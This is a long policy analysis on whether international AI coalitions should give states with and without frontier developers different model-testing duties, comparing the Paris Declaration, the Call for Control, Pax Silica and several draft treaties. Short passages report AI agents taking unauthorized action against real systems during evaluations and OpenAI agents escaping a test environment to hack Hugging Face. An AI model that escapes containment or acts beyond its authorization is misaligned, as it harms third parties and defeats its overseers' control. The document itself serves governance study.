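# Should AI coalitions set different testing terms for states with and without frontier developers?

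## What are testing terms, and which kinds of state would have to meet them?

Researchers and company leaders have proposed that states deal with advanced AI by forming coalitions, whose members accept common rules in return for benefits such as access to chips or to each other's markets. A coalition's entry terms are what a state must do or accept to join. A testing condition is an entry term that requires someone to evaluate AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Public sources show no coalition with a binding testing condition as of December 2026, and how to design one is still undecided.

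Coalitions need to decide whether every member should have the same testing duties. Very few states have a company that builds the most capable models. Others have the data centres where those models run, and many only use them, so governments would have to do very different things to meet a duty to test.

### What the tests look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract. Since "most capable" is hard to define in law, legislators usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law, S.B. 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to models from 10²⁵ upwards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, cites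 estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two. Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed the White House that spring, is not one of the three, perhaps because outsiders know too little about its training. Because the number of operations is a rough proxy for capability, a coalition would want a way to add models by name, as the European AI Office already can.

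*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about it hold. Evaluators may set a model tasks, attack its safeguards (red-teaming) or compare what people achieve with and without its help. Auditors and certifiers verify claims about the model. The distinction matters for a coalition because a state that cannot evaluate a model may still be able to verify that someone else did.

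In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold in four areas. In outline, the testers would ask:

- for cyberattacks, whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software;
- for biological weapons, whether it gives real help to someone trying to make or use one;
- for loss of control, whether it resists correction or shutdown, or gets round human oversight;
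- for automated AI research, whether it can do the work of building better AI, which could bring on the other dangers sooner.

Amodei runs a company that such a rule would bind, but his list overlaps with what legislators have chosen. Every US state bill in the CSIS comparison covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and most add loss of control. CSIS did not find automated research among the risks in those bills, so it is the least settled of the four. The EU's longer list includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, so a coalition that adopted it would require more of whoever does the testing.

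Testing is also hazardous. Schwab and colleagues report that across ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people. Requiring every coalition member to run such tests might increase the number of places where this can happen.

### Why make testing a condition of entry?

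A government can pass a testing law without any coalition, but it will have difficulty applying that law to developers based abroad. The best-known models are available in most countries, but the state where a developer has its headquarters is by far the best placed to order tests before release. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer and found none outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. All twenty have to govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax".

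A coalition can make access to chips, markets or AI's benefits conditional on meeting its standards. Amodei proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, and admit further countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Trager and eleven co-authors (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions against common standards. Participating states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a milder arrangement, in which access to AI's benefits depends on compliance with safety protocols. Existing groups do not go as far as any of these proposals. The US-led Pax Silica initiative concerns supply chains, as Anews' *US, 9 partners sign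 agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports, and the Paris Call of November 2026 covers testing but is not binding.

The members in each of these proposals are states, but companies own the models. A testing condition therefore requires a government to make sure that someone tests them. How it can do so depends on the country's place in the supply chain between developer and user.

### Home, host and deployer states

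A home state has legal authority over a company that develops frontier models. The United States is the clearest example. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to evaluate models before public release. On 12 June 2026, the US government used its authority over Anthropic to issue an export-control directive that, by CSIS's account, blocked access to two of the company's models for anyone who was not a US citizen.

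A host state has data centres that train or run frontier models developed by companies based elsewhere. Canada is becoming one. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes a voluntary agreement between the Canadian government and leading AI companies on new data centres. The agreement covers noise, pollution, water and electricity, but the report mentions no terms about the models that the data centres would train or run.

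Canada also has a developer, Cohere, in which the federal government plans to invest $1.6 billion. Schwab and colleagues still count Canada among the states without a frontier developer, because Cohere's estimated training compute falls below the threshold in S.B. 53. They treat France, the home of Mistral AI, the same way. One much larger training run could make either country a home state.

In a deployer state, people and firms use frontier models, but nobody there develops or hosts them at scale. Kenya is close to a pure example, yet Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample. States outside the two leading AI powers have also pressed for common rules. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in September 2026 Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries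 called for standards and verification for frontier AI, without the United States or China.

One state can fit all three categories at once. American companies build frontier models, American data centres can serve foreign developers as well as domestic ones, and American banks, hospitals and agencies are users too. It is safer to treat the categories as roles that add up, so the United States would have to meet whatever terms a coalition sets for each one. "Deployer state" fits a country whose only role is using the models.

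### Four things that can differ

Lavanya Rajamani, a scholar of international law, described to a workshop of the UN climate talks how treaties treat states unequally. An obligation may bind some states and be voluntary or absent for others, or only some states may have targets and timetables. All states may also have the same obligation, but with different stringency, a later deadline for some, or a softer response if some fail to meet it. French and Rajamani note that environmental treaties since 1990 have also featured financial and technological support for developing countries.

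The terms of a testing condition specify what a state must do, by when, with what help, and how others will check. The two hypothetical versions below set terms for a condition that no company may release an untested frontier model.

| | Uniform terms | Differentiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| What is required | Every member forbids release before testing and keeps a body able to run the tests | Home states run or order the tests and can block release; host states forbid data centres to serve untested models to the public; deployer states let public bodies buy only tested models |
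| By when | On the day of entry | Home states on entry, host states after one year, deployer states after three |
| With what help | Each member pays its own way | Home states share results and methods and pay to train other members' staff |
| How others check | The same outside inspection for all | Outside experts examine the home states' tests; deployer states file a yearly report |

A coalition can vary one of the four terms (tasks, deadlines, help or checking) and hold the others equal. If all members owe the same tests but some have three extra years, the inequality ends on a known date, whereas it may never end if they owe different tasks. Help has the least to build on, since *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that there is still no systematic international mechanism for AI development assistance. A coalition that promised help would have to create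 a way to deliver it as well as supply the help itself. Unequal checking can undo equality in the other three terms, because a member whom nobody inspects has lighter terms in practice, whatever the text requires.

A rule's wording can also make it hard to place in either column. For example, a treaty could require any state with authority over a frontier developer to have that developer's models tested before release. This rule would apply to every member in the same words, but at present it would burden very few. If Cohere crossed the threshold, Canada would have to comply at once, whereas a treaty that named the home states would need an amendment to add Canada.

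The word "release" needs the same care, because a rule that applies only at release doesn't cover harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

### The two positions

The case for uniform terms is that they are simple and leave no gaps. One rule is easier to write and enforce than three, and no member can attract a company's training run or product launch by offering lighter treatment. Companies may also gain. Amodei argues that coordinated policies would burden industry less because firms could work to compatible standards. Trager and his co-authors follow this logic in their certification proposal. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a jurisdiction whose rules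 are too lax, or which fails to enforce them, goes without a certificate and can lose valuable trade relationships.

Supporters of differentiated terms argue from what states can do. Kenya has no ready way to make OpenAI hand over a model before release. A Kenyan institute built to test models would have none to test unless a company or another government gave it access, and the cost of building it might keep Kenya out of a coalition. Rajamani gives two principled grounds for unequal duties, a state's contribution to the problem and its capacity to act. She adds the practical ground that commitments suited to national circumstances bring more states in, but notes that states denied favourable treatment may grow disenchanted, in which case differentiation would drive members away too.

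ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that under the Paris Call declaration, each actor takes on responsibilities according to its role, with one set of commitments for developers and another for policymakers. This distinguishes companies from governments but leaves open whether a government with a frontier developer should owe more than a government without one.

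Much of the disagreement is about facts. If developers can easily move their work to a country with lighter terms, the gaps that worry the first camp are real. Otherwise, uniform terms add less safety than they seem to. The second camp's case is weaker if deployer states would join anyway to get the chips and models.

### Role and wealth

A state's role in AI and its wealth are separate reasons for giving it different terms, and they often support different terms. Dennis and colleagues classify states separately by each. They define "frontier AI states" as the countries that host the companies developing the most advanced models, chiefly the United States and China as of January 2025. They define low- and middle-income countries as those with a national income per head of $14,005 or less in 2023.

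The Netherlands is rich and has no frontier developer. When it launched its international AI strategy, the Dutch government (2026) described Europe's AI infrastructure as dependent on a few non-European providers. China is the opposite case. It has frontier developers, but Dennis and colleagues list it separately from the high-income countries where AI development is concentrated. Schwab and colleagues defined their group by position in the AI economy because a test of economic advancement would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria. Their sample therefore includes Kenya as well as Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

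Whether a state has a frontier developer mainly affects what it must do and how closely others need to check it, while its wealth affects how much time and money it needs. A coalition that set terms by income alone would give China lighter terms than the Netherlands, although China has frontier models to test and the Netherlands has none. If it considered only whether members had developers, it would offer Kenya and the Netherlands the same help, which the Netherlands doesn't need. A rich state without a developer can fairly say that it lacks the legal authority for some tasks, but it has little basis for requesting extra years or a subsidy for the rest.

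## What do current AI declarations and draft treaties ask of each kind of state?

Between September and November 2026, governments signed two declarations that call for testing frontier models. Neither is binding, and neither gives home, host and deployer states separate duties. More exact terms exist only in proposals, one from the head of an AI company and four from researchers, and no group of states has adopted any of them. A declaration signed by governments can still leave all the testing to companies, so it matters who would have to act under each text.

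### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the more recent of the two signings on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same declaration under different titles. The Dutch version has the fullest list of governments. Nine states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

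Early counts of the declaration's endorsers differ. BetaKit and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, both reported six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same totals and a note that the list was still changing. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, but news coverage since then appears to show none.

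The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. None of the nine governments is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. This matters for testing because the declaration contains promises from leading developers but none from the US government, which is best placed to enforce them. France has authority over Mistral AI and Canada over Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues placed both companies below the threshold for a frontier developer. The UK is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

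The signatories (policy makers, researchers and developers) promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on loss of control and on misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amodei's list is similar but includes automated AI research as a separate item. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. These steps would make later tests easier to compare, but they set no deadline for testing any particular model.

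The declaration divides responsibility between policy makers and developers "based on their role in this ecosystem", and its provisions for developers are much more specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, known limitations and risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down. Policy makers only "recognize the need" for laws that settle liability for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The only concrete promise they make on their own is to offer whistleblowers a secure channel for raising concerns.

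Even the developers' testing duty comes with broad conditions. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with existing practices. A company that already admits outside testers could therefore sign without changing anything, while others could argue that a given test was inappropriate. The shutdown promise is firmer and covers training and internal use, so it would apply to an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

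All signatories, both governments and companies, are also to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", backed by independent third-party evaluation. For Anthropic, the most obvious competent authority is in the US, whose government has promised nothing under the declaration. The words "or recognized" seem to let Sierra Leone comply easily by adopting another country's standards and accepting tests done elsewhere. The UK has its own testing institute and could write the standards that Sierra Leone recognizes. The commitment therefore allows states to do very different amounts of work and does not oblige any particular state to take the larger share.

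The published versions of the declaration also differ on verification, which matters to a coalition. The French and Dutch texts include it among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The Canadian text lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management, perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft. None of the three texts creates a body that could verify anything.

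Under the declaration, countries without their own testers may gain access to evaluation methods and results. The signatories expect existing networks to make these "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", and they single out the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies. The declaration does not provide for money or training, so a government that wanted to build an institute would still have to pay for it.

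Critics have focused on enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

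The signatories may also understand the common framework differently. After the meeting, according to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her British counterpart, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, and his government wants to advance international standards during its G20 presidency in 2027. On Takaichi's view, the framework could be a shared method that each state applies as it likes, while Burnham's plan would need terms closer to uniform.

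### The Call for Control

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a shorter statement that attracted more governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were absent. France, Japan and the UK later signed in Paris. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists.

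The Call has wider support among states far from the frontier of AI development. Kenya, South Africa, Moldova and Kazakhstan signed it, as did the United Arab Emirates and Germany, but no companies signed.

The Call first demands that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is stronger than the wording in Paris, because it has no exception for tests that a developer considers inappropriate. But testing is mandatory only if some authority requires it, and the Call does not specify which one. Norway could pass a law that keeps untested models off the Norwegian market, but the Call does not commit it to do so. Such a law also would not give Norwegian officials access to a model before its release in California.

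The Call asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The last request is the closest either declaration comes to differentiated terms, since it implies that some countries have capacity to share and others need it. That distinction has little to do with where developers are based. Singapore, for example, has no frontier developer but could be among the countries that help, because it has a government testing institute. The Call sets no amount or deadline for this help, and a country that received none would have no way to claim it.

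The leaders also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the idea. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call does not specify those thresholds and creates no mandatory testing regime. The institution would depend on information from developers' home states. If a model crossed a threshold during an internal test, its developer would probably know first and the developer's government second, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed the Call.

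### Coalitions with a home state inside

The United States belongs to an AI coalition with different aims. It announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of silicon and other minerals used to make the semiconductors that AI depends on. On 15 November 2026, six days after the Paris meeting, ten countries signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

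Press accounts of the declaration mention no testing terms. It sets out which technologies and infrastructure the members regard as sensitive and treats protecting them as a shared task. Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains* lists the five working groups that it proposes. Their subjects are:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
- the adoption of AI in key sectors;
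- cooperation along the supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security;
- security and resilience.

A testing term would fit most easily into the last of these, although the reports describe security mainly in terms of supply and infrastructure. But the State Department's statement refers to "a common baseline" for members. If that baseline ever covered model behaviour, Pax Silica would have an advantage over the Paris signatories, because its leading member can give orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Japan and the UK have now signed both declarations, so they would be the obvious governments to raise the subject.

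In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the intended headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it largely as a way to help developing countries build capacity and gain access to AI. The global governance plan that China published at the same time favours a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, but it is only a list of aims. The proposal for the organisation did not make testing a condition of membership, and it treated deployer states mostly as recipients of help. If members added a testing condition, it could apply to Chinese developers, which no coalition led by the United States can reach.

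The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June 2026 could combine chip supply with model testing, which Pax Silica and the two declarations keep apart. If the coalition made his rule on third-party testing one of its admission standards, the United States would have to turn the rule into law and apply it to several of the world's largest developers. A member with no developer would adopt the same rule but have no models to test.

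Amodei's terms for admission create another inequality, because the founders would write the standards and later entrants would have to accept them. A country without a developer might be in either group. An early member such as the Netherlands, which has valuable chipmaking technology, could have more say over the testing rule than a larger economy that joined later. Chinese developers would presumably remain outside, and the coalition would have to limit the risk from their models by restricting chips.

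### Drafts that certify a state's rules

The researchers' drafts specify the consequences for a state that does not comply more fully than the declarations do. In the proposal by Trager and his co-authors, the certifying organisation would inspect governments, and those governments would inspect companies.

They take this method from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee the safety of their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force reviews states' controls on money laundering and publicly names the states with serious weaknesses. Neither body needs the power to punish anyone, because other governments, banks or businesses can respond to a bad result from both.

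For AI, the penalty would be trade restrictions. Participating states could ban imports that depend on uncertified AI and stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions. Trager and his co-authors suggest that a jurisdiction might have to adopt both controls to be certified. This would prevent a member from benefiting from certification while selling chips to uncertified states.

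The standards would be the same for everyone, but a failure would hurt each kind of state differently. Other countries would turn away products made with an uncertified home state's models. An uncertified host state could no longer buy chips for its data centres. A deployer state could suffer from another state's failure. If a Kenyan firm designed clothes for export with a model from an uncertified country, members could refuse the clothes even if Kenya itself had a certificate. Kenyan exporters would therefore have to find out and document where the AI in their supply chains came from, which is a considerable duty for a state with nothing to test.

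Trade penalties would be hardest to use against the United States, the most important home state of frontier developers. If it had no certificate, members would have to refuse goods made with the help of ChatGPT or Claude, including many of each other's. The threat is much more credible against a country whose models few foreign firms use.

Certification has a practical advantage for deployer states, which would not necessarily need a national institute that can test frontier models, because inspectors would look at a country's laws and whether it enforced them. The organisation would still have to write the standards, which would determine how much a country without a developer had to put into law.

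Haydn Belfield (2025) also uses certification, but relies more on chips than on trade in general. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* proposes four institutions, including an International AI Agency that would monitor national rules on frontier AI and certify those that were adequate. Under another, the Secure Chips Agreement, states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield models this agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in that it would keep a dangerous input from states outside the system.

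The national rules he envisages include risk assessments and approvals in advance, reports on data centre use, and checks that a model must pass before release. Home states would handle most of the approvals and release checks because they have the developers. Host states could require the reports because they can regulate data centre owners even when they can't regulate the developers. This division is more useful than one between "policy makers" and "developers", and it follows from the content of the rules, so no list of the states in each group is needed.

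Belfield's penalty would matter most to host states. A country whose economic plans depend on data centres would lose them if it could not replace its chips, whereas a country that reaches models over the internet might not notice for years. The penalty also depends on states outside the three categories. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. The agreement would fail if these suppliers kept selling to uncertified states. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore have a heavy enforcement duty even if they had no frontier developer, and a coalition that classified its members only by developers and data centres would overlook that duty.

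Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Several governments would then share the role of home state and would need to agree on which of them could order a test or stop a release.

### Drafts that control the training run

Certification judges a state's laws. Two other drafts would give international bodies a more direct role in whether a model is built at all.

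In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would set a compute threshold, and development above it would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Development could otherwise continue, which makes the treaty conditional.

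Only states whose companies crossed the threshold would have audits to arrange, so the treaty would not need separate classes of state. Power over the audits could be spread more widely. Kenya was a founding member of the existing network of government institutes, which the Paris signatories refer to by its earlier name. That network compares methods and cannot give orders to a company. If it had the power to pause development, officials from countries without a developer could take part in stopping a training run in the United States. The American government would have to give the network's decision force in American law, a bigger concession than any in the two declarations. How the institutes would vote therefore matters as much to developers' home states as what they would test.

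Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to forbid the largest training runs outright. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply these limits:

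- no training run above 10²⁴ operations;
- advance notice and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- no further training of an existing model that takes more than 10²³ operations.

The draft's highest limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and a hundredth of the one in California's S.B. 53. Nobody could train a new model large enough to reach either threshold, so there would be no new frontier models to test before release. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The draft also prohibits research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

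Since the United States and China are not expected to trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. Members would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, in a facility open to monitoring. Home states would give up the most, because their companies would have to stop their main line of research. But many countries that neither develop nor host frontier models would also have sites to declare, because a university or a medium-sized company can own more than 16 such chips. The limits are the same for all members, and of all the texts this one would put the most direct controls on deployer states.

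Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that technical progress could weaken the agreement. If developers found ways to produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, a training run below the limit could become dangerous, and members would have to lower the limit and inspect even smaller clusters.

### Duties by kind of state

Most of these texts use the same wording for every state. The table shows what that wording would mean in practice for each kind of state. A state with several roles would have the duties in every column that applies to it.

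| Text and status | Home state | Host state | Deployer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration (signed, not binding) | Ensure compliance with national safety standards and independent evaluation; neither the US nor China has signed | Same commitment | Same commitment, which it could meet by recognizing another state's standards |
| Call for Control (signed, not binding) | Coordinate standards, report serious incidents and widen access to evaluation; neither the US nor China has signed | Same | Same, with a claim to expertise and trusted evaluation that it cannot enforce |
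| Amodei's coalition (proposal) | Make developers submit to third-party tests, if the coalition adopts his rule | Meet the coalition's standards in return for chips | Meet the same standards, with no models of its own to test |
| Pax Silica (declaration signed) | Protect supply chains; no reported testing term | Same | Same |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed in 2025) | No testing condition | No testing condition | No testing condition; main recipient of help |
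| Trager and co-authors (draft) | Regulate developers to the common standard or lose markets for their models | Meet the standard or lose access to chips | Meet the standard and keep AI from uncertified states out of exports |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (draft) | Have developers audited above a compute threshold and enforce any pause | Help to enforce a pause if the training takes place there | No audits unless a company crosses the threshold; possible role through an institute |
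| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (draft) | Run certified approval and release rules | Run certified rules, including reports on data centres | Have certified rules if it wants to import advanced chips |
| Scher and co-authors (draft) | Stop training above 10²⁴ operations | Open large chip clusters to monitoring | Open any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s to monitoring |

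## Which testing tasks can each kind of state carry out?

To test a frontier model, a government needs skilled testers and access to the model. Skilled testers can work in any country. Access depends mostly on which state can give orders to the developer, and this changes as a model moves from training to everyday use.

A tester can learn a good deal from the version that any customer can buy. Harder questions need more:

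- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which allow a tester to retrain it or study its inner workings;
- unreleased versions, which may be more capable than anything on sale;
- a version with its safeguards switched off, which reveals what a user could do after getting past the developer's filters;
- computing records, which show how many chips a job used and for how long;
- usage logs, which record what people asked for and what the model did.

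The table covers six stages that a model goes through. Its last column names the state that could compel access by law, although companies now grant much of this access by agreement.

| Stage | Task | Access needed | State that can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Confirm the size of the run; test early versions | Computing records; weights or unreleased versions | Host state for records at its sites; home state for everything |
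| Internal use | Measure the strongest version; review what its agents did | Unreleased version, safeguards off; internal logs | Home state |
| Release | Check the developer's tests and the finished safeguards | Test reports; the version about to go on sale | Home state; a large market such as the EU, for models sold there |
| Hosting | Check what runs in a data centre; stop it if necessary | Site, chips and customer records | Host state |
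| Local use | Test in local languages and systems; check modified models | Released model; local systems; modified weights | Deployer state |
| Incident response | Work out what happened and warn those affected | Developer's logs; data centre records; victim's own logs | Home, host and affected state, each for its own part |

### Before release

During training, a model exists only on computers that its developer owns or rents. The developer's home state can order the company to admit testers even if those computers are abroad, because the company's managers and much of its property are within reach of the state's courts. No other state can easily do the same. A state that hosts the computers could seize them, but it would still need the developer's help to run a sensible test on a half-finished model.

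The home state's power matters even more once staff start using the model internally. A company may give its researchers a version without the public filters and let it act as an agent for hours. Testers need the same version to find out how dangerous it is. They also need the logs, because an agent that behaves well in a short test may behave differently during a long task.

The United States has mostly not used this power. CSIS reports that the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. Illinois has gone furthest among the American states, with a law that requires third-party evaluation. Lawmakers in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills before the final versions. A coalition that expected Washington to guarantee tests would therefore be asking for a new federal requirement.

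### Release into a large market

The EU can demand some testing of American models because their developers want European customers. Its AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI model or system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use an AI system in their work. Both terms refer to organisations. A Paris hospital or a French ministry can be a deployer.

CSIS lists four main duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act lets companies evaluate their own models. A voluntary Code of Practice commits signatories to use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already judged safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts.

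The Act also lets the European AI Office evaluate a model directly. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe. If a developer kept a model for its own staff in California, the EU would have a much weaker claim to examine it.

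Smaller states could copy the Act's wording, but they don't have as large a market behind it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer point out in *Global AI Governance* that small states can seldom reach the responsible people or the assets of a foreign company that breaks their rules. They see more promise in regulating deployers, who are local and have to obey.

The AI Act's deployer duties show what that could involve. They apply mainly to sensitive uses, such as recruitment and medical diagnosis. When these rules take effect, deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Kenya could impose the same duties on Kenyan banks without asking OpenAI for anything.

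### What host states can add

A host state has authority over buildings, electricity and the companies that rent out chips. It can use that authority to check a developer's account of how much training took place.

Large training runs are difficult to hide from the owner of the data centre. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a big run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. The owner could detect a job of that size from customer bills and electricity use without ever seeing the model, but could not tell from those records whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

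The records can also be misleading. Thousands of busy chips might be running an existing model for customers rather than training a new one. If a developer split one training run between data centres in Canada and Norway, each government would see only part of it. Host states would have to pool their records and compare them with the developer's own records, which the home state is best placed to demand.

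Inspectors can visit a site to count chips and check that the equipment matches the company's declarations. If something goes wrong, the host state can order the operator to disconnect the machines. That would stop the work there, but a developer with a saved copy of the model could start again in another country. An effective shutdown would require all the host states to act together, or the home state to order the company to stop.

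Few legislators have tried to give data centres these duties. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of computing clusters check who their customers were. CSIS notes that the EU's legislators never considered extending supply-chain duties to computing providers. Host states therefore have useful powers in principle but little existing law to copy. A deployer state could also acquire some of these powers by requiring companies to keep part of the AI supply chain within its borders, an option Hacker and colleagues discuss. If a state with a small market tried this, companies might withdraw their services.

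### Local use and modified models

Some tests are best done where people use a model. A developer in San Francisco may not know how fraudsters write in Kiswahili, and it has no right to test an agent on a Kenyan hospital's booking system. The hospital can allow that test, and the Kenyan government can require it.

States can do much of this work with released models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, which the government has been working to patch faster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that organisations in Singapore can apply to use Anthropic's latest launched models to test their own cybersecurity. Such tests can find the weak systems that a dangerous model would attack, though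 they cannot prevent its release.

Deployer states also have a clear role in testing open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Testers can examine these models without permission, although the largest require expensive hardware. A local company can retrain a model for its own purposes (fine-tuning) and may weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident. The original developer and its home state may never see that version.

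European law has been unclear about when a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties. Hacker and colleagues found two readings of the AI Act. Under the first, any fine-tuning makes a company a provider, at least for the changes it made. Under the second, which they prefer, a company becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's risks, though everyone who fine-tunes a model should still test whether the risks have grown.

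Guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 instead use an indicative threshold, under which a company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing safeguards can take far less. For this task, a coalition would do better to ask deployer states to test what a modified model does, regardless of how much computing the modification took.

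### British tests of American models

A government can test AI models without having authority over their developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes voluntary agreements under which major developers let the UK AI Security Institute test models before deployment. In October 2026 the institute was evaluating new models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's London headquarters may give Britain some influence over Google, but Britain lacks that source of influence over OpenAI and Anthropic.

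The institute's skill helps explain its access. NDTV Profit calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and companies get useful findings from it. A new institute elsewhere would have to pay for comparable staff and persuade developers that it could run hazardous tests safely.

But the home state can interrupt this arrangement. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before British testers received them. In a letter that month, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model.

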